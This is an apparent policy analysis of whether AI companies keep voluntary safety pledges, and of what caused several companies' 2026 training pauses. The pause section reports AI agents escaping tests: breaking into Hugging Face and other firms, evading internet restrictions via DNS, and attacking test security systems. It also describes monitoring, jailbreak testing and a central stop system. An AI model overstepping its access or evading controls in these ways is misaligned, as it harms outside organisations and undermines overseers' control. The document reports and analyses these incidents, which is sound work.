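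Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public material showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (76%), and the team settled the rest by discussion. That agreement rate is respectable, since random guessing would have produced about 50%, but it also shows that the wording of the commitments left a lot of room for judgement.

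The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, the last company to sign, scored 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in its abstract and 23% in its results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has full marks in the results table but is listed in the text among eleven companies that scored zero. But a zero here means that a company published no evidence of good security, and a company with excellent security might have sensible reasons for not publishing the details. The signatories had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments.

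Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and related ways of labelling AI-generated audio and images, but those without models that generate audio or images got the points automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies want their customers to know about anyway. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

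### Twelve frameworks on paper

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, covers only what companies have written. The researchers scored twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

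Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. The Emirati company G42 came third with 24%, though SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it was willing to accept. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like a dedicated executive risk officer, and eight of the twelve companies scored zero on that criterion.

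These scores are low partly because the standard is high. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational. A high score would not prove much about safety either, because the criteria test whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could earn points for a clear threshold set too high for any of its models to reach.

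Scoring only the text also changes the ranking. Meta scored 21%, slightly ahead of Google DeepMind at 20%. Meta had made more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring its models after release, while Google DeepMind had used more discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Anthropic's score is also out of date. It applies to Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which still contained the pause pledge.

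### Nine companies and a mixed grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most recent of the broad scorecards, assesses promises, disclosures and conduct together. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

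For risk assessment, the experts looked at tests that companies had run on their current models. For safety frameworks, they graded the documents and how companies govern risk, and no company scored higher than Anthropic's B−. The experts could weight the indicators as they saw fit, so Anthropic's overall C+ does not show what share of its promises it kept.

Some of the evidence also comes from a survey of the companies themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), Anthropic answered that it had a whistleblowing policy that was not yet public, so outsiders could not have confirmed what it contained. Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey, and the four that did not (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) took the bottom four places. Companies that neglect safety may be less inclined to answer, but missing answers may also have lowered their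 grades, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the indicators.

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so it cannot impose some of the safeguards that a closed developer can. That may explain a low grade for safeguards, but it is a poor excuse for not publishing the framework that Mistral promised in Seoul.

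| Study | Companies | Scoring | Typical result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Average of 53% | What companies had disclosed by the end of 2024 |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 | 65 weighted criteria | Median of 18% | What companies wrote in their frameworks |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | 37 indicators, graded by seven experts | Median of D− | Promises, disclosures and some conduct up to June 2026 |

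The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause alone as they approached dangerous levels of capability. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. None of the four necessarily broke a promise, because a company can delete a clause before it applies. A study that counted only broken promises would therefore have missed this change.

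### Missed deadlines and late reports

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is one of the easiest to check. When *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* appeared in September 2024, only four companies had frameworks, and thirteen others had promised to publish one before the Paris summit in February 2025. By late 2025, Stelling and colleagues had found twelve published frameworks. They list six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

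xAI published a draft just in time for the summit and said it would finish a revised version within three months. It took until August 2025. In July, in the meantime, it released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model's tests and limits), despite having committed to share its evaluation results. The draft had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final framework, published a month later, left those thresholds out.

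xAI does not appear to have explained the delay in public. It could reasonably say that a draft was not binding. But dropping a threshold just after releasing a model that exceeds it is what critics of self-written rules worry about, whether or not the company removed it for that reason.

Whether Google kept its commitments depends on what counts as a release. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said the model was still experimental and that it would publish full documentation when the model became generally available, which happened in June. If general availability counts as the release, the card was early. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outside testers,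 including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

Even a few weeks' delay matters because the card is supposed to inform people about a model's risks while they decide whether and how to use it. If a company can call a widely available model experimental, it can choose when its duty to report begins. OpenAI similarly relied on its own reading of an unclear rule in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

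### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the 20%. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

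Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it, but he did not address the 20%.

The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and the company was growing quickly. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, that fifth would be only 2.5% of its total three years later. The pledge also set no amount for any year, so OpenAI could have used almost none of the computing power in the first year and still said it had three more to catch up. It is hard to prove that a promise like this has been broken before its last day, and by then the people who cared most about it may have left.

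### The lapses that Anthropic reported

Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024 and published a review of how well it had followed that version. It reported two lapses besides the tests it finished three days late and the placeholder tasks it replaced.

One was that some of its tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or counting the best of many attempts. Such omissions can make a model look much less capable than it is. If a model succeeds at a task in 20% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A tester who tried only once might conclude that the model was well below a threshold, even though a determined user could easily get the result by trying repeatedly.

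The other lapse was that, in one area, Anthropic had relied on rough forecasts instead of designing its tests to establish the first policy's sixfold safety margin.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It may have been right about models of that period, but it was assessing its own compliance. The company deserves some credit for publishing the review, since few other developers have published anything similar and outsiders probably would not have discovered the missing techniques.

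Anthropic's response was more mixed. It responded to three of the four lapses at least partly by changing the policy. It lengthened the interval between tests, clarified the rule about placeholder tasks and added a note about the difficulty of predicting the margin. For the fourth lapse, the missing techniques, it changed only its practice, by starting to track such gaps. It concluded more generally that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed a better process for tracking compliance. A more flexible policy would reduce the number of future lapses even if nobody at Anthropic behaved differently.

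Anthropic has also kept some promises that took real work, such as the one that led to its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's best claim that its framework changed its behavior concerns the ASL-3 safeguards. It first activated them in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make weapons. Anthropic describes this as its precautionary approach to ambiguous results.

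To comply with the standard for released models, Anthropic developed classifiers that block help with biological and chemical weapons. It says the policy gave it the incentive to build them, and that it could do so alone "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

This is more persuasive than a general statement that a policy improved the company's culture, because it includes a standard, a product that engineers built to meet it, and a date. It is also plausible, since companies tend to give a team that is blocking a launch the staff it asks for.

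But this account comes mainly from Anthropic, which gave it while arguing that its new Roadmap would push staff in the same way. Other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. Anthropic presents this as a sign that its approach spread, which may be true, but any large developer might have built something similar once its models became capable enough in biology. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers also showed that an announced safeguard does not always work.

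How demanding each commitment was also matters. Anthropic met the less demanding ASL-3 requirements after narrowing the security standard. It then rewrote the policy, perhaps for good reasons, and withdrew the more demanding commitments for higher levels before its models reached them.

### Why keeping a promise does not show that it mattered

A company complied if it did what it promised. Whether the promise influenced the company depends on what it would have done otherwise, so a company can keep a promise that had no effect on its behavior, or break one that did.

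Suppose three companies promise to spend some share of their computing power on safety research. The numbers are invented.

| Company | Promised | Spent | Would have spent anyway | Kept the promise? | Effect of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 6% | 6% | Yes | None |
| B | 20% | 10% | 4% | No | 6 points |
| C | 10% | 10% | 5% | Yes | 5 points |

Company B changed the most even though it broke its promise, while Company A kept a promise that achieved nothing. A scorecard that counted kept promises would rank A level with Company C and put B last. If companies expected to be scored this way, the easiest way to do well would be to copy A and promise only what they already planned to do.

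Companies write their own frameworks, so they can choose promises that are easy to keep. The two Roadmap goals that Anthropic gave itself six weeks to meet are a mild example. A promise can also become easier to keep after a company has made it, because the technology improves or customers start to demand the same thing.

None of this excuses Company B. People may have joined it, invested in it or argued against regulation because they believed the 20% figure. Broken promises do harm even when the effort behind them did some good, and a regulator would struggle to rely on a company that usually did half of what it said it would.

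### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies have a much longer record with voluntary promises. The American industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accidents and communication with people living near their plants. In its early years, the programme did not require outside certification and had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

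*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. American law already required factories to report their toxic emissions, so the same kind of data existed for both groups. King and Lenox adjusted for how toxic the chemicals were and for each factory's size and line of business, so that a large plant would not look worse just for making more.

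The study found no evidence that joining the programme made companies improve faster. Members improved more slowly than non-members. A plausible reason is that a careless company could benefit from the programme's good name while others did the work, because nobody would expel it. The association later required members to get outside certification.

AI frameworks resemble early Responsible Care in that companies wrote the rules, together or alone, and could break them without a formal penalty. But the chemical study could draw on many factories and a decade of yearly emissions, while only a handful of companies build frontier AI. Their frameworks are also meant to prevent rare catastrophes, so a year without one is weak evidence that the safeguards work. Failure can be easier to spot in AI, though, because a framework may require a particular safeguard at a particular level of capability,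 whereas the Responsible Care codes were mostly about management.

Comparing members with non-members would also understate the programme's effect if it led non-members to clean up too, perhaps because they did not want to look bad beside members. Likewise, Anthropic believes that its policy encouraged rivals to adopt similar ones. If it did, comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would miss some of the good that Anthropic's policy did.

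### A comparison that would isolate the effect

In an ideal experiment, someone would assign promises to companies at random and compare their behaviour afterwards. Nobody can do that, but researchers can get closer by looking at the same practice before and after a promise, in a company that made the promise and in a similar one that did not:

effect = (change in the company that promised) − (change in the company that did not)

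Suppose an outside inspector scored the security of two companies. The first company's score rose from 30 to 60 after it promised better security, and the second's rose from 25 to 45 over the same period without any promise. The promise would get credit for only 10 of the first company's 30 points, because the second company's 20-point gain suggests that security was improving generally. This assumes that the two scores would have risen by the same amount without the promise. That is a strong assumption, since a company may promise something because it is already working on it.

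Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023 and averaged 69% in the study by Wang and colleagues. Eight more signed that September and averaged 45%. The second group had only two months less to act, so the promise itself is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They scored each company only once, so they could not measure how much any company changed. They recommend that companies report what they did to keep each commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed what they did.

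According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, over half of them that year. Several had shown little sign of writing one before they signed in Seoul, so the promise and its deadline probably led some of them to publish. But new laws in Europe and California were also approaching, and publishing a document takes a company relatively little effort.

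Researchers could also study what happens when a company withdraws a promise. Version 3.0 turned Anthropic's strongest security requirements into recommendations for the industry but kept its ASL-3 protections. If work towards the stronger security slowed after February 2026 while ASL-3 work did not, that would suggest the old requirement had influenced what Anthropic did. If both continued at the same pace, the requirement may have mattered less than its defenders thought. To make the comparison, researchers would need internal records of staff and spending, which METR's team at Anthropic might be able to see.

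Internal records could be more convincing evidence about a single decision than any score. An evaluator would want to see a launch plan from before the company found that a safeguard was missing, the finding itself, and the decision to wait. If the plan for Claude Opus 4 had an earlier date, and staff moved it because the classifiers were not ready, then the policy delayed the release. If the classifiers were finished long before the model, the policy might still have caused the company to build them, but it did not cause a delay. The same records would help show whether the halts of 2026 resulted from a company's framework, an accident or outside pressure.

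## The pauses and delays of 2026: what caused them

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each halted or delayed work on some of their most capable models. Security incidents explain the halts in the summer and September better than safety frameworks do. AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers, and the companies stopped work to fix the weaknesses. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August is the halt most likely to have been caused by a written clause, but the clause probably explains only part of what the company did.

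### OpenAI's halts in July and August

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can turn software flaws into working attacks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

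OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra. During the pause, it attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses, isolated them better from the internet and extended its monitoring. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

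On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new tests that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The next day it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

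Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI always intended to release Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced the broad release, it limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

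### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error during training and got limited internet access. It contacted an outside chatbot using DNS requests, the lookups computers make to find websites. The Insider reports that another model, which OpenAI had assigned to monitor the training, detected this.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months, after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September and reports that OpenAI also stopped testing these models and letting them use tools. The company had announced the wider pause by 25 September and resumed training on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. The pause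 lasted about six to eleven days.

OpenAI has since introduced a central stop system called Control Room. Before a model produces an answer, the software that runs it must get authorization from Control Room, which blocks the request if someone has stopped the job. A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, OpenAI's research on frontier models also stops. The system makes a pause much quicker to start, but OpenAI still has to decide when to start one.

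On 28 September, while training was still paused, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to KTVU, the company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

### Anthropic's restricted release and summer halts

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, its spring 2026 model. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic therefore appears to have kept Mythos Preview from the public until it had safeguards against misuse. The company's framework has no cybersecurity threshold, so it did not require the restriction if the main concern was hacking.

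On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations during them. A month later, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Between those two announcements, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. That view may be compatible with Anthropic's later pause, because Anthropic paused only some of its training, but it made the companies sound more different than they were.

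### Anthropic's November measures

Dario Amodei announced further delays on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had led to the decision.

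Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six-week delay as a delay to a model's public release, but it applies to pretraining. The pause on releases has no fixed length. That pause was probably quite new, since *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) notes that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

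Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic was also moving technical employees from its core capability teams to safety and security work. Dozens had already moved, and more than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. If that is accurate, the delay involved a real change in priorities, because a company that only wanted to appear cautious could have postponed a training run without reassigning senior capabilities staff.

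As the last measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei called this an experiment and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic finished three models between July and October, or roughly one every 40 days. If it kept up that pace and every model were subject to the wait, a 14-day wait would leave its researchers without the newest model for about a third of the time. Under a 60-day wait, they would always be at least one model behind, and under a 90-day wait at least two. The voluntary version would therefore slow development slightly, while the proposed law would mean that researchers could never use the newest model to build the next one.

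### Meta and Google

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company. An outside testing firm had misconfigured a cybersecurity test, which gave the model access to the internet. Meta also delayed a Muse launch because of safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. It is unclear how long the delay lasted or whether the hacking caused it.

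Google does not appear to have announced a comparable halt, although it also had an incident in May, when Gemini broke into three companies during a test. It guessed a password in one case and found publicly available login details in the others. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's recent gains to self-improvement.

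### The halts compared

In the table, "none cited" means the company explained the halt without citing a clause in its framework. "None known" in the last column means no outsider appears to have publicly confirmed that the work stopped.

| Halt or delay | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Clause that required it | Condition for resuming | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
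| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, spring | General release | Restricted access | Unclear; Fable 5's guardrails suggest misuse | None known | Apparently, guardrails against misuse | Visible to the public |
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Other uses of the models | Hugging Face break-in | None cited | Approval of each job | None known |
| OpenAI, two weeks in July and August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Some other training | Hugging Face break-in | None cited | Stronger isolation and monitoring | None known |
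| OpenAI, Astra, from 7 August | Release, and work below the new security requirements | Work that met them | Possible Critical capability | Preparedness Framework, at least in part | Meeting the requirements | None known for the internal halt |
| OpenAI, largest training run, until 28 August | That run | Smaller runs and tests | Need for more evidence of safety | Unclear | New safety and security requirements | None known |
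| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations; riskier training environments | Other training | Alignment and security | None cited | Unclear | None known |
| Meta, Muse, by September | Launch | Unclear | Safety and security | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| OpenAI, September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models | A model's access to the internet | None cited | More safeguards | None known |
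| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, from September | Planned October release | Unclear | Unauthorised behaviour | Possibly the Preparedness Framework | Unclear | Press reports |
| Anthropic, next model, November to January or later | Pretraining | Other research and existing products | Security of weights; alignment | None cited | Enough progress by January | None known |
| Anthropic, new frontier models, announced 30 November | General release | Existing products | Inadequate misuse classifiers | None cited | Better classifiers | Visible to the public |
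| Anthropic, one frontier model, announced 30 November | Full internal deployment | Limited internal use | More testing | None cited | Stronger monitoring and controls | None known |
| Anthropic, waiting period, announced 30 November | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | Safety research | Keeping people involved in AI development | None cited | 14 days after training | None known |

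Much work continued during every halt. Outsiders could see delayed releases, but the public has mostly had to rely on company statements about halts inside companies. METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to check the November delay.

### Did the framework stop Astra?

There is good reason to think a clause caused a halt if the company halted soon after making the finding the clause describes, stopped the work the clause covers, and took steps it did not take for similar models outside the clause. The Astra case meets these tests fairly well.

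OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day of its finding about the model, and Axios reported that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI required monitoring of reinforcement learning and of tests that involved tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship. From 7 August, it also monitored Astra in all other work with tools. The Hugging Face break-in would explain the general rule, but the extra monitoring of Astra began with the finding about that model, which had played no part in the break-in.

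OpenAI, however, attributed the two-week training pause, which applied to several models, to the Hugging Face incident. Even without a framework, a company whose agents had just broken into another business would probably have tightened its security, and would have been nervous about a new model that was even better at hacking. So some of the Astra restrictions might have followed anyway.

The instruction to "halt further development" at the Critical level may never have stopped anything by itself. When OpenAI formally placed Astra at that level on 1 September, it had already decided that the conditions for going ahead were met. The post announcing the classification also concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and OpenAI had restarted its largest training run four days earlier.

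This order may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI needed time to test Astra properly and could build safeguards meanwhile. But a company that controls both findings can always make them on the same day. The milder rule seems to have mattered more. It requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI expects to reach Critical.

OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards without a published standard for this level, but its evidence was encouraging. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried.

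These results alone do not show that the remaining risk was acceptable. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker making five attempts would have about a 36% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once (1 − 0.915⁵). The attacker would still have to get past OpenAI's classifiers and its monitoring of high-risk accounts. OpenAI's leaders still had to judge how much protection these safeguards provided together and whether it was enough for a Critical model.

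GPT-6.1 Astra is the next most plausible case of a release being held back because of a framework. OpenAI had written that a model with Astra's hacking ability could cause serious harm by acting without authorisation, even if no user was malicious. If the newer model was at least as capable but less reliable about staying within its instructions, OpenAI would have had a strong reason under its framework not to release it. But OpenAI does not appear to have cited the framework, and the researchers' objections might have been enough to stop the release without it.

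### Did Anthropic's policy require the November delays?

Anthropic's pretraining delay looks like a discretionary pause. Anthropic declared that its automated research threshold had been reached 20 days before Amodei announced the delays, but its policy requires a delay at that threshold only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all relevant competitors have strong safeguards. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which hardly suggests a clear lead, and Anthropic has not claimed that all its rivals have strong safeguards.

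The release hold is slightly harder to classify. Anthropic's policy commits it to maintaining its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons, which rely heavily on misuse classifiers. But Amodei wrote that the classifiers fell short of the standard that "more capable models require". He seems to mean that they missed a higher standard for new models rather than the existing one.

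Semafor reported that when Anthropic dropped its pledge in February, an executive questioned the point of "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". In June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown but not a unilateral one. In November it delayed its next model on its own, while Google continued to release new ones. Anthropic was evidently still willing to accept some competitive disadvantage, but without the pledge it could choose the date, length and conditions of the delay itself.

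### Incidents

Incidents are the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's July and September halts and Anthropic's summer ones. The incidents preceded the halts, and OpenAI's fixes addressed what had gone wrong. OpenAI added isolation and monitoring after agents escaped through poorly isolated, unmonitored systems. When a model reached the internet in September, the company resumed training with internet access cut off.

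Accounts of the September pause differ somewhat. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links it to a series of security incidents, including one involving the chatbot. If so, repeated failures may have reduced OpenAI's confidence until a fairly minor one was enough to stop training.

An incident does not always lead to a halt. Google's model broke into three companies in May, but Google does not appear to have stopped anything. One possible reason is that the attacks were simpler, since guessing a password takes much less skill than finding an unknown flaw. Another is that hardly anyone outside Google knew about them until September. OpenAI could not keep its incident quiet because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself.

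### Staff and public pressure

The clearest case of staff influence is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI reportedly halted because of researchers' concerns. Staff can see test results that outsiders cannot, and OpenAI would struggle to replace many of them if they resigned.

Anthropic was under pressure from people it had long counted as allies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A few days later, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested against recursive self-improvement outside its headquarters. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to them.

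The waiting period addresses part of the protesters' complaint quite directly, but they wanted a ban. Amodei had already argued for slowing down in September, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He may simply have been acting on what he believed. He and the critics were also reacting to the same events, so it is hard to tell how much the critics influenced him.

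### Expected regulation

Amodei set out both Anthropic's delays and his proposals for a federal law in one essay. He published it less than a month after midterm elections in which, according to Johnson, voters had turned against AI companies. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for his party's new majority.

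A company that expects a law has good reasons to adopt a mild version first. It can learn how the rule works, show that it is practical, and influence what legislators write. Amodei acknowledged some of these reasons, describing the voluntary measures as first steps towards his proposed framework and as a demonstration that Anthropic believed in it.

This explanation fits November much better than the summer, when OpenAI had reason to stop its agents from breaking into more companies whether or not it expected a law. Regulation would also explain the 14-day wait better than the pretraining delay, since a company can show that a waiting period works without postponing its next model.

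### Commercial motives

Both companies said their pauses hurt their competitive position. A six-week delay would use up almost half the lead of a developer that was three months (about 13 weeks) ahead of its nearest rival. OpenAI said its September pause hurt its position too, although it lasted less than two weeks.

It is hard to estimate how much Anthropic lost by the delay. A company can use idle chips for other work, and Anthropic had just finished training three models, which it could study and improve in the meantime. A postponed training run may also benefit from better methods when it starts. Anthropic probably lost more from the staff transfers than from the six-week delay.

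Caution can also be good for business. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to companies that would be very unhappy if a model attacked their own or their customers' networks. After another serious incident, either developer could face lawsuits and lose sales. This motive would have been strong even if OpenAI had never written a framework.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, eleven days after they began trading, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. It is unclear from one day's rise what investors were reacting to. Nolan mentions weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, which might have excited some of them. The rise also does not show that the company expected it. It is unclear whether Anthropic decided on the delay before or after it sold its shares.

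The most plausible account is that incidents caused most of the summer and September halts, the framework added restrictions for Astra, and researchers' objections helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra. The November delays probably had several causes, including Amodei's change of mind, criticism from safety researchers and the prospect of a law. Internal documents could change this account, particularly if they showed that OpenAI would have continued with Astra if the framework had not existed.

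### Amodei's proposed law

The law Amodei proposes would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outsiders they licensed, would test models and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A waiting period, which a qualified agency could extend, would prevent a model from building its own successor without human involvement.

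The final part concerns the pace of development. Regulators could limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or block them from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until safeguards caught up. Amodei prefers the second option because it gives companies an incentive to make their models safer. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws.

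This is close to the pause pledge that Anthropic withdrew in February. The main differences are that a regulator would decide when it applied and that it would also bind Anthropic's competitors. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". He still rejects a general halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

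### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for shared limits on how far AI can surpass people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Companies would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI thinks the test at the first threshold should be whether developers can still reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

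OpenAI used its September pause to argue that AI developers need shared safety standards, which would let the company be careful without falling behind. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

But sixteen companies, including OpenAI, had already promised in Seoul not to develop models whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. OpenAI's call for a very similar rule two and a half years later suggests that the Seoul promise does not reassure it enough about its rivals. Amodei's proposal implies the same doubt. Both companies are willing to stop some work alone for days or weeks, but neither offers to keep that work stopped until its safeguards are adequate, even if others continue.

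To define the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* text fragments (tokens) that actually appear, its perplexity is:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing at random among eight equally likely options.

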